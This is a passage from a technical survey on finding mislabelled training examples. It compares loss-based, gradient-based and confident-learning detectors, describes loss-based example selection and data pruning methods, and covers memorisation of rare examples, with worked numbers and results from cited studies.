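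The decay is greater when the aim is to count the errors. A simple estimate of the noise rate is the share of training images for which the network's prediction differs from the label. On the worst set, where 39.4% of the 5,000 sampled labels were wrong, this estimate was 39.5% after two epochs and 0.6% after 40. On CIFAR-100N, where the true rate was 41.3%, it fell from 42.0% to zero.

The early estimate works because the network predicts the true class of most mislabelled images before it memorises their labels. Baygorrea and Gomes got similar figures with a perceptron trained from scratch on MNIST. When 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels were wrong, its predictions after five epochs differed from 21.0%, 40.9%, 60.7% and 80.0% of the labels, respectively.

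Stopping early also causes errors, because the network disagrees with correct labels that it has not yet learnt. After two epochs, ViT-S disagreed with 8.8% of the original labels in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10H, where Li and colleagues gave each of 10,000 images the label chosen by one random annotator, the disagreement was 27%, although only 5.2% of the labels were wrong. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, the networks predicted fewer than half of the labels after two epochs, although 60% of the labels were correct. The right time to read the loss therefore depends on how quickly a network learns the task, and someone without clean labels has to guess when that is.

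### Removing the factor 1 − p

When only the finished network is available, its gradients can still help identify labelling errors. As a network fits a label, the factor 1 − p shrinks the whole gradient of that example. Li and colleagues remove this factor by dividing the absolute values of each example's gradient by their sum, and call the result the gradient allocation. Suppose a network had three weights and an example's gradient had absolute values of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 when p was 0.1. If p rose to 0.99 and nothing else changed, the values would fall to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Divided by their sum, both sets give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

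The algebra guarantees only that the factor disappears. The pattern also changes as the weights change, so experiments are needed to tell whether it still distinguishes wrong labels. In the classifier's last layer, it mostly stops doing so. Over 11 settings with ViT-S, a test based on that layer alone had an average AUC of 0.957 after two epochs and 0.654 after 40. A test based on the network's last four blocks had an average AUC of 0.958 after 40 epochs. This fits the earlier finding by Stephenson and colleagues that memorisation changes the last layers most.

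The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's input, which depends on the image, with an error signal, which depends on the label. A cat labelled "dog" has the inputs of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its pattern matches neither the typical cat nor the typical dog. Changing its label to "cat" makes both parts match. The label-swap test uses this as follows:

1. Compute the gradient allocation of every image under its assigned label, using one set of weights in each of the last four blocks.
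2. Average the allocations of all images with the same label.
3. Measure how similar each image's allocation is to the average for its own label, and subtract its similarity to the closest other class. The result is the margin.
4. Pretend that the image belongs to that closest other class, recompute its allocation and its margin.
5. Flag the image if the margin is larger under the new label, and propose the new label as a correction.

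Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" has a similarity of 0.84 to the average dog and 0.80 to the average cat, a margin of 0.04. Relabelled "cat", it has a similarity of 0.92 to the average cat and 0.80 to the average dog, a margin of 0.12. The label-swap test flags the photograph because the margin is larger under the new label, even though the original margin was positive. Recomputing the margin under another label matters most when errors are common, because wrong labels then distort the class averages. With 58% of the labels wrong, only 4% of the images had a negative margin after two epochs, but the label-swap test flagged 59%.

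On the worst set, the label-swap test reached an AUC of 0.965 with the finished ViT-S, compared with 0.757 for the loss. Its AUC fell to 0.784 without the normalisation and to 0.765 when the normalised gradients kept their signs. Across 22 noisy image settings, its average AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.838 for the loss and 0.888 for a similar margin computed from the network's final features. In all 22, it beat every other score that used only the finished network.

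Someone who still has an early copy of the network can usually do without the label-swap test. In seven of the eight settings Li and colleagues compared, the plain loss after two epochs had a higher AUC than the label-swap test after 40. The early copy is a worse choice when the task is hard and the wrong labels come from similar classes. In a test with 1,000 plant and animal species, where 40% of the labels had been changed to a related species, ViT-S had already fitted 23% of the wrong labels after two epochs, while it was still learning the right ones. The label-swap test had an AUC of 0.756 after epoch 2 and 0.852 after epoch 40.

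### What the label-swap test misses

The test finds obvious errors much more often than subtle ones. On CIFAR-100N, it caught 54% of the labels from the wrong superclass, but only 28% of those with the right superclass and the wrong class, such as one kind of tree for another. With 1,000 species, it found 97% of the wrong labels when the replacement species was random, but only 49% when it was a related species.

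CIFAR-10H shows that the difficulty comes partly from the images. About 51 people labelled each image, so their answers reveal which images people find hard. Images where fewer than 90% of the annotators chose the true class had 62% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. The test with ViT-S found 11% to 18% of the errors on those images and 39% of the errors on the rest.

The share of flagged images therefore tends to underestimate the noise rate. It equals the true rate multiplied by the recall (the share of wrong labels that the test flags) and divided by the precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong). On the worst set, this gives 39.4% × 0.716 / 0.973 = 29%. On CIFAR-100N, the estimate was 19.2% and the true rate was 41.3%.

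The estimate works as a lower bound because the precision is high. On CIFAR and Food-101, an average of at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the test flagged at most 1.0% of the images in clean training sets. A buyer could reject a batch of labels with many flags, but few flags would not show that a batch is clean. Precision was lower on Food-101N, whose labels come from web searches for dishes, at 74% for ViT-S.

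### Confident learning

Another way around memorisation is to score each example with a network that did not train on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turn these out-of-sample probabilities into a count of the errors between each pair of classes:

1. Train four networks by cross-validation to get out-of-sample class probabilities for every image.
2. For each class, compute a threshold: the average probability of that class over the images that carry its label.
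3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. Leave the image out of the count if no class reaches its threshold.
4. Count the images for each combination of assigned label and likely true class. Scale the counts up so that they add up to the number of images with each label.
5. Remove the images whose likely true class differs from their label, and train a new network on the rest.

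Setting a separate threshold for each class corrects for a network that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", and a photograph labelled "dog" gets probabilities of 0.50 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". Only "cat" reaches its threshold, so the method counts the photograph as a cat mislabelled as a dog, even though "dog" has the higher probability. If 1,000 images are labelled "dog", and the method counts 600 as dogs, 200 as cats and 200 as neither, scaling the dog and cat counts to total 1,000 gives an estimated 750 dogs and 250 cats.

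One variant of step 5 removes the 250 images labelled "dog" that have the lowest predicted probability for that label. These images have the highest out-of-sample loss, so this variant ranks by loss within each label, as Gui and colleagues did. Unlike their method, it sets the cut-off from the counts, so it needs no guess about the noise rate.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the networks' probabilities equal the entries of the transition matrix and the matrix is diagonally dominant. A second proof allows limited errors in each probability. Both proofs assume that mistakes depend only on the true class, which is not the case for the workers' CIFAR labels. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that the method depends on accurate confidence scores, which get worse when a network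 trains on wrong labels, and that cross-validation takes a lot of computing time.

Li and colleagues compared confident learning with the label-swap test on ViT-S. These are averages over 11 noisy settings, apart from the time and the clean data:

| | Confident learning | Label-swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | four networks, ten epochs each | none |
| Time on CIFAR | about 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 images |
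| Separation AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Flagged labels that are wrong | 85% | 94% |
| Estimated noise rate, as a share of the true rate | 93% | 74% |
| Flagged in CIFAR-100 with clean labels | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The difference in AUC could be due to chance. Confident learning estimates the noise rate more accurately, and the label-swap test flags fewer correct labels as wrong.

Confident learning did much worse when 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class were changed to one similar class. Its AUC was 0.691, compared with 0.935 for the label-swap test and 0.590 for the finished network's loss, and only 56% of the labels it flagged were wrong. This is probably because the network's probabilities must be within 0.1 of the optimum under 40% pair noise, and a network trained on three quarters of 50,000 noisy images can easily be further off than that.

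Out-of-sample scoring is not clearly better than in-sample scoring done at the right point in training. In all six label sets listed above, the in-sample loss after two epochs had a slightly higher AUC than confident learning, for example 0.980 against 0.967 on the worst set, and it needed no extra training. In a benchmark of detection methods on image and tabular data, Pickler and colleagues also found that out-of-sample scores did not consistently improve detection, and that most methods other than confident learning did better in-sample. The most reliable score in their benchmark averages the network's predictions over a whole training run.

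If the images in a separate held-out set are worse than the training images, a high loss may also reflect image quality rather than a wrong label. Li and colleagues added random pixel noise to held-out CIFAR-10 images without changing any training label. The disagreement-based estimate of the noise rate rose to 13 to 19 percentage points above the true rate in the training set, and the confident learning estimate rose to as much as 10 points above it.

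### Text classifiers

The finished-network scores are much weaker on text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, on news articles that people had labelled by topic, where 37.8% of the labels were wrong. They also trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa with 40% symmetric noise to judge the sentiment of a sentence, recognise duplicate questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

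After training, the loss had an average AUC of 0.564, and the other scores from the finished model had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, close to guessing. For DeBERTa on the news articles, the loss had an AUC of 0.46, so wrong labels had a lower loss than right ones slightly more often than not. The label-swap test was the best of these scores in every setting, with an average AUC of 0.723, but this was well below its results on images.

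The test also flagged too few texts to estimate how many labels were wrong. With RoBERTa's finished model, it flagged about 1% of the news articles, which included about 2% of the wrong labels. On the three artificial tasks, its estimates of the share of wrong labels after one epoch were between 40.2% and 46.8%, close to the true 38.8% to 40.1%. Most fell to between 2% and 12% once the models had fitted the wrong labels. The exception was RoBERTa on duplicate questions, where three of the five runs never fitted the wrong labels and the final estimate averaged 25%.

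### Does cleaning improve the model?

A detector is useful for training only if removing what it flags leads to a better model. Li and colleagues removed the flagged images from the whole training set and trained again with the same settings. For comparison, they removed the same number of images with the highest final loss, and separately the images flagged by confident learning. These are averages over the 11 noisy settings for ViT-S:

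| Images removed | Share of removed labels that were wrong | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.3% |
| Highest final loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| Label-swap test | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Loss was still useful after the network had memorised the wrong labels. On the worst set, 69% of the images with the highest loss were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all images, and removing them raised accuracy from 72.1% to 81.0%. Using the label-swap test instead raised it to 89.1%, and using confident learning raised it to 90.5%. Randomly removing as many images as the label-swap test did changed accuracy by less than two points in every setting, so the gain came from the choice of images rather than the smaller training set.

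The number of wrong labels a method removes can matter more than the share of its removals that are correct. On CIFAR-100N, 95.5% of the images removed by the label-swap test had wrong labels, against 84.2% for confident learning. But confident learning removed a third of the images and the label-swap test only a fifth, so about 18% of the remaining images had wrong labels after confident learning and about 26% after the label-swap test. The retrained networks reached 78.9% accuracy with confident learning and 75.7% with the label-swap test.

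Cleaning helps little when few labels are wrong. With 9% of the labels wrong, cleaning with the label-swap test raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.3%, and on clean data it changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Fang and colleagues report gains in many settings after cleaning image data that had 5% to 40% symmetric noise, especially on a 100-class part of ImageNet with heavy noise. Their method combines each image's disagreement with its neighbours' labels, its distance from the nearest cluster centre and its average prediction error during training.

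In a very different data set, cleaning did not help. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied 870,514 apps that another research team had observed twice. The label is "removed" if the app had left the store by the second observation, and "stable" otherwise. People use these labels to predict which apps break the store's rules, but developers also withdraw harmless apps, and some spam apps have not been caught yet.

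They used three detectors. One looks for apps with unusual features, another for apps whose nearest neighbours mostly carry the opposite label, and a third for apps whose label disagrees with the out-of-sample prediction of a simple classifier. They removed the flagged apps from the 609,359 training apps and retrained a prediction model made of decision trees. Its AUC here measures how well it tells removed apps from stable ones in the test set, not how well it finds wrong labels:

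| Apps removed from training | Number | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Classifier disagrees | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Flagged by at least one | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give two explanations. The apps that all three detectors flag make up less than 1% of the data, so correcting them could hardly change the result even if all their labels were wrong. The larger groups contain many difficult apps that help the model find the boundary between the classes. The simple classifier is also linear, so it disagrees with correct labels whenever the true pattern is more complicated than it can represent.

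The test labels come from the same two observations and contain the same kinds of error. If a model correctly predicts that a harmless app would not break the rules, the prediction counts as a mistake whenever the developer happened to withdraw the app. It is therefore unclear whether cleaning failed or whether errors in the test labels hid an improvement. The CIFAR experiments avoided this problem by measuring accuracy against the original test labels.

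It is also uncertain how many of the flagged apps have wrong labels. A model trained only on apps flagged by all three detectors had an AUC of 0.25, so it predicted mostly the opposite of the test labels, and Dobles Montalvan and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic errors. But two of the detectors flag apps because their labels contradict the general pattern, and a model trained only on such apps would make reversed predictions even if all the labels were correct.

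Virus scans provide more independent evidence. Among the removed apps that two scanning tools rated as malicious, apps flagged by all three detectors appeared at 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest criterion. This fits with developers having withdrawn many of the flagged apps themselves, although an app can also break the store's rules without being malware. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set.

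## Training on the highest-loss examples

Many of the apps that Dobles Montalvan and colleagues removed may simply have been difficult. A network usually has most to learn from examples it still gets wrong, so several methods for speeding up training use high-loss examples more often, the opposite of small-loss selection and self-paced learning.

### Selective Backprop

Training on an example takes a forward pass, which computes the prediction and its loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as long. The factor 1 − p makes the gradient small on examples that the network already fits, so the backward pass is mostly wasted on them. Jiang, Wong and colleagues proposed Selective Backprop in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019). It runs the forward pass on every example and the backward pass on a random selection that favours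 high losses.

The method selects an example with probability q^β, where q is the example's percentile among the most recent losses, from 0 to 1, and β controls how selective the method is. The average of q^β over all percentiles is 1/(β + 1), so the method selects 100% of the examples at β = 0, 50% at β = 1 and 33% at β = 2. With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of selection, the median example 25%, and one at the 10th percentile 1%.

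Selective Backprop got within 20% of ordinary training's final error 1.2 times as fast as ordinary training did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3.4 times as fast on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers. Jiang and colleagues think the method works best when many examples are redundant or easy.

Training on the highest-loss examples reached a final error close to that of ordinary training when 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images had random labels. When 20% did, the final error was higher because the network fitted the wrong labels.

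### Loss-based importance sampling

Selective Backprop changes the objective the network is trained on, because it gives hard examples more weight than their share of the data. Importance sampling corrects for this. It draws example i with probability g_i and multiplies its gradient by 1/(N·g_i), where N is the number of examples. An example drawn four times as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts a quarter as much each time. On average the update is the same as in ordinary training, but it can vary less from batch to batch.

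The variation is smallest when g_i is proportional to the length of the example's gradient, which normally requires a backward pass to compute. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) instead use an upper bound on this length that depends only on the network's last layer and takes little more computation than the loss. Their earlier paper, *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), used the loss itself, which they later judged a poor approximation. For example, with cross-entropy, if p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the factor 1 − p in the gradient hardly changes. Sampling in proportion to the loss therefore oversamples the examples that the network gets most confidently wrong, and wrong labels are common among these.

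Scoring examples also takes time, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret switch importance sampling on only when it should save time overall. They decide using τ, the factor by which an ordinary batch would have to grow to reduce the variation as much. For B candidates, τ = B·Σg_i², where g_i is each candidate's share of the total score. If the method keeps one of four candidates, τ is 2.5 when their scores are 11, 1, 1 and 1, and 1.4 when they are 5, 5, 1 and 1.

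Running forward passes for four candidates and a full training step on one example takes as much computation as seven forward passes. An ordinary step on τ examples takes as much as 3τ forward passes, so the method is sure to save time only if τ is above 7/3, or about 2.33. It should use importance sampling for the first batch and uniform sampling for the second.

### What happens when the data are corrupted

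Hu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 25% or 50% of the training images. They gave the images random labels, shuffled their pixels with one fixed permutation, or replaced their pixels with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network for 100 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The table gives the best test error, with the speed-up in brackets. The speed-up compares how many backward passes ordinary training and the other method need to reach an error within 1.2 times ordinary training's best. A dash means the method never reached that level.

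| Corruption | Ordinary training | Selective Backprop, 50% selected | Selective Backprop, 33% selected | Importance sampling, at most 33% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 4.26% (2.0×) | 4.39% (3.0×) | 4.81% (1.7×) |
| 25% random labels | 8.53% | 9.03% (2.0×) | 12.28% (–) | 8.65% (1.0×) |
| 50% random labels | 13.27% | 14.66% (1.5×) | 33.73% (–) | 13.20% (1.0×) |
| 25% shuffled pixels | 4.98% | 5.48% (2.0×) | 6.31% (–) | 5.71% (1.1×) |
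| 50% shuffled pixels | 6.88% | 7.71% (2.0×) | 9.95% (–) | 6.95% (1.0×) |
| 25% Gaussian inputs | 5.27% | 5.68% (2.0×) | 7.18% (–) | 5.35% (1.0×) |
| 50% Gaussian inputs | 6.72% | 8.47% (–) | 17.92% (–) | 6.89% (1.0×) |

On clean data, selecting a third of the examples made training three times as fast and added only 0.11 percentage points to the error. With random labels on half the images, the same setting raised the error from 13.27% to 33.73%. Selecting half of the examples was safer but still gave a higher error than ordinary training in all six corrupted settings.

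Hu and colleagues found that both methods consistently put a larger share of corrupted examples in the training batches than the dataset contained. We can calculate the worst case for Selective Backprop, in which every corrupted example has a higher loss than every clean one. If a share c of the data is corrupted, corrupted examples make up 1 − (1 − c)^(β+1) of the selection. With random labels on half the images, 45% of the labels are wrong, so up to 70% of the selected labels could be wrong at β = 1 and up to 83% at β = 2. At 83%, only 17% of the selected cat images would be labelled "cat" and about 9% would carry each other label, so the shared pattern that normally protects a network from wrong labels would be much weaker.

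Importance sampling lost its speed-up but mostly kept its accuracy. Hu and colleagues believe the switch left it off for most steps, so the network trained almost as usual. The formula for τ supports this. When many examples have high losses, the scores are more like 5, 5, 1 and 1 than 11, 1, 1 and 1, and sampling isn't worth the extra computation. The corrective weights cannot explain the result, because Hu and colleagues tested a version without them.

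A variant of Selective Backprop ranked examples by the entropy of the network's prediction instead of the loss. Entropy does not depend on the assigned label, so if the network confidently recognises a cat labelled "dog", this variant tends to skip the photograph. With random labels on half the images, entropy gave a speed-up of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the loss.

With Gaussian inputs, entropy did slightly worse than the loss. The network's predictions on images of pure noise are uncertain, and their entropy can be as high as 2.3, the maximum for ten classes. Ranking by entropy therefore protects against wrong labels but not against inputs that contain nothing to learn.

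### Pruning the data set before training

One can also score examples once, rather than choosing them in every batch, and train later networks on a smaller data set. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) show in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* that leaving one example out of a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, and that this change is at most a constant times the length of the missing example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect on the loss on other examples.

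The error-norm score, EL2N, approximates the length of an example's loss gradient after the first few epochs. It takes the network's predicted probabilities, subtracts 1 from the entry for the assigned label, and computes the square root of the sum of squares. In a ten-class problem, a network that gives the label a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an error norm of 0.11. An even spread over all the classes gives 0.95, and a fully confident wrong answer gives the maximum of 1.41, whereas the loss has no upper limit.

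Paul and colleagues averaged the score over ten training runs, because scores from a single network worked less well, and removed the examples with the lowest scores. Removing half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved accuracy, and removing a quarter of CIFAR-100 lowered it by at most about one percentage point. Scores computed with one architecture also worked for pruning the data used to train another. At extreme levels of pruning, accuracy dropped sharply, perhaps because the remaining hard examples no longer covered all the kinds of image in the test set.

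Paul and colleagues found that networks were more accurate when trained without the very highest-scoring examples. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by score and trained networks on 40% of them at a time, moving this window from the easiest images towards the hardest. Accuracy rose as the window moved up, then fell when it reached the top. The best window excluded the 500 or so highest-scoring images, or 1% of the data. When they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best window excluded more of them.

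They describe the highest-scoring examples as mislabelled images, unrepresentative members of a class, and objects shown against unusual backgrounds or from odd angles. They recommend using a validation set to choose the ends of the window, and warn against discarding high-scoring examples without one. A hard example may be the only one of its kind in the training set, and then the network has to memorise it to classify similar images correctly.

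Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, reproduced Paul and colleagues' results for the error norm after 20 epochs, but not their claim that gradient lengths from untrained networks could already identify the important examples. Pruning by these scores did no better than random pruning. A software bug had loaded the latest saved network whenever someone asked for the one from step 0, so the original "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

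Scores from an untrained network mostly reflect the size of an image's pixel values. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient length is the error norm multiplied by the length of the input, and before training the error norm is about the same for every image. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the scores and input length on CIFAR-10.

*BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) tested the scores on text with a pretrained language model. Scores computed very early in fine-tuning led to lower accuracy than those computed later, so timing matters for text too.

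### Subtracting the loss of a held-out model

Mindermann and colleagues argue that training should aim to reduce the loss on new data, not on the training set. The ideal method would train on each candidate example and measure how much the loss on a held-out set falls, but this is far too slow. By Bayes' rule, that reduction equals how much the held-out data would improve the prediction of the example's own label. It can therefore be calculated as the example's loss under the current network minus its loss under a network that has also learnt from the held-out set.

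Updating that second network throughout training would still be expensive. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a small model trained once, on the held-out data alone. The resulting score is the reducible holdout loss:

reducible loss = loss under the current network − loss under the held-out model

The second term estimates the part of the loss that training on other examples cannot remove. Here are some made-up values for four photographs:

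| Photograph | Loss under the current network | Loss under the held-out model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat mislabelled "dog" | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Dog, already learnt | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Dog, not yet learnt | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Dog of a very unusual kind | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Selecting by loss would pick the mislabelled cat first, but selecting by reducible loss picks the dog that the network has not yet learnt. If the network later memorises the wrong label and the cat's loss falls to 0.01, its reducible loss becomes −4.5, so the method still won't pick it. The method can, however, select wrong labels that follow a pattern, because the held-out model learns them too.

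In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues trained on the top tenth of each large batch. These are the final test accuracies:

| Data set | Uniform sampling | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

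Selecting by loss did far more damage here than in Hu and colleagues' experiments, probably because it kept only a tenth of the examples. Selecting by reducible loss lowered accuracy by at most one point when the labels were noisy. On Clothing1M, it needed two epochs to match the best accuracy that uniform sampling reached in 50. Over several architectures, it took 18 times fewer training steps on average, even though the held-out model was only 62% accurate.

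The CIFAR comparisons favour the method somewhat, because its held-out model learnt from half of the training images, which the other methods did not use. A version that used cross-validation with two small models instead of extra data gave similar speed-ups. On Clothing1M, the held-out model used a tenth of the ordinary training data, so the method had no such advantage.

The method also tends to skip unusual examples, like the last dog in the worked example. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. Selecting by loss picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, and selecting by reducible loss picked somewhat fewer. Picking fewer helps average accuracy when those classes are equally rare in the test data. Mindermann and colleagues note that it could harm minority groups, and suggest training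 the held-out model on data without this imbalance.

### Comparisons with fairer baselines

Later tests found much smaller benefits. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, compared selecting by loss with keeping a random part of each batch, a baseline that Jiang and colleagues had omitted. On four image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, selecting by loss did not consistently beat random selection. Its performance dropped significantly with 10% label noise, although Jiang and colleagues had found little harm at that rate.

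Balles and colleagues also found that the gradient from high-loss examples was further from the full data set's gradient than the gradient from a random selection was. Jiang and colleagues had reported that high-loss examples preserve the gradient's direction better than random ones do. Both results can hold, because Jiang and colleagues compared directions and saw the advantage only after the first epoch, while Balles and colleagues measured the combined difference in direction and length in an untrained network.

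*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested Selective Backprop and reducible loss when training the language model BERT from scratch. Every method had the same computing time and a learning rate that fell to its final value by the end of that time. Some earlier comparisons had measured the baseline partway through its schedule, when a high learning rate was still holding back its accuracy.

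Neither selection method improved on ordinary training. After 24 hours, the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, was 78.3 for ordinary training, 77.9 for Selective Backprop and 77.8 for reducible loss. Choosing the batches with reducible loss made training take about 5.3 times as long. When Kaddour and colleagues ignored the extra time, reducible loss lowered the validation loss only from 2.21 to 2.19, and its GLUE score was 77.2, against 77.8 for ordinary training. Mindermann and colleagues had counted epochs instead of computing time, arguing that extra machines could score examples in parallel.

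### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept the step of subtracting a second model's loss but changed which model they use. *Unsupervised Active Learning via Natural Feature Progressive Framework* (2025) describes how reducible loss spread to reinforcement learning and to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, and applies a related idea to choosing which examples people should label. In language modelling, similar methods score individual tokens.

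*BLADE* (2026) argues that a fixed reference model becomes outdated as the main model improves. Once the main model's loss is close to zero on most examples, the difference between the two models' losses mostly reflects which examples had a low loss under the old reference. *BLADE* therefore synchronises the reference with the main model at regular intervals.

*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) tracked how often each CIFAR-100 image was used in training when 20% of the labels were noisy, and found that loss-based methods kept choosing the same noisy images. *K-ABENA* (2026) proves that the biased gradient from selecting by loss alone can keep training from reaching the lowest average loss when labels are very noisy or classes are very unequal. It corrects the bias by weighting each example by the inverse of its selection probability. This gives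 wrong labels only their usual influence on training but does not remove them.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, compared selection methods while fine-tuning two language models. Each method kept 64 of every 128 examples, and the table shows average accuracy over four tasks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming:

| Examples used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
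|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2% | 68.5% |
| Random half | 52.6% | 66.8% |
| Half with the highest loss | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Half with the highest reducible loss | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| Half chosen by leave-one-out gradients | 56.5% | 70.9% |

Selecting examples by loss was barely better than choosing them at random. Selecting by reducible loss was about a point better than random, but still worse than using the whole batch.

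The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method, LOOM, which measures how well each example's gradient agrees with those of the other examples in the batch. Earlier gradient-matching methods compared each example with the average of the whole batch, including itself. Suppose a typical example in a batch of 128 has a gradient of squared length 1 and an average inner product of 0.1 with the other 127 gradients, while a noisy example has squared length 25 and an average inner product of 0. With the self-comparison included, the noisy example scores 25/128 = 0.20 and the typical one 0.11. Without it, the noisy example scores 0 and the typical one 0.1.

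When Chen and colleagues added wrong labels to the data, LOOM selected them less than a fifth as often as expected from their share of the data. A wrong label often produces a large gradient that agrees with few others in the batch, so gradient agreement can help identify wrong labels when the size of the loss does not. A rare but correct example may also have a gradient that agrees with few others in a batch of 128. If LOOM skipped such examples, Chen and colleagues' average accuracies would hardly show it.

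## Telling mislabelled examples from rare correct ones

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.05 to the label "cat" on a photograph of a hairless cat, and the same probability to the label "dog" on a photograph of a tabby. Both examples have a loss of 3.0. Small-loss selection drops both, so the network never learns what hairless cats look like. Training more often on high-loss examples avoids that, but it also teaches the network that the tabby is a dog.

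### The long tail

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why dropping both photographs hurts accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as breeds of cat or camera angles, and assumes that a network may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. Many image and text collections have a long tail, meaning that rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the data. In such a data set, many subpopulations appear exactly once.

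Fitting the only training example from a subpopulation can raise accuracy by about 1/n if that subpopulation makes up 1/n of future data. The gain is close to zero if the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. The two cases can't be distinguished from one example, so a network has to fit the outliers as well to get the gains.

The expected gain per single example is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once:

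τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency, and its chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). Suppose the tail consists of 100 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n and 1,000 with a frequency of 0.01/n. About 37 of the first kind and 10 of the second will appear once. A network that fits all 47 examples gains an average of 0.79/n from each, although about a fifth of them add only 0.01/n each.

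Feldman also calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each one the network fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and fitting none of these examples adds about 7 percentage points.

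The memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without an example, comes from the same paper. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if the score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. The hairless cat and the mislabelled tabby both score high, because a network trained without them would predict a different label from the one given. The score therefore identifies examples that a network has to memorise, whether or not their labels are right.

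The data set contains many tabbies labelled "cat", which contradict the label "dog" on the mislabelled tabby. It may contain nothing that resembles the hairless cat, in which case the other examples neither support nor contradict its label. Feldman argues that memorising a wrong label in a common subpopulation is unnecessary and can do harm. If the only example of a subpopulation has a wrong label, the error can't be detected from the data, and the best policy is still to fit the label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other.

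That policy assumes errors are uncommon. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists a low noise rate among the assumptions of Feldman's argument and warns that memorising may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

### What removing memorised examples costs

Measuring the memorisation score directly would take millions of training runs, because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest.

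On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The high-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the mislabelled images should have raised accuracy, so removing the atypical ones probably lowered it by more than 3.4 points.

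Feldman and Zhang also searched for the test images that each memorised example helps. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

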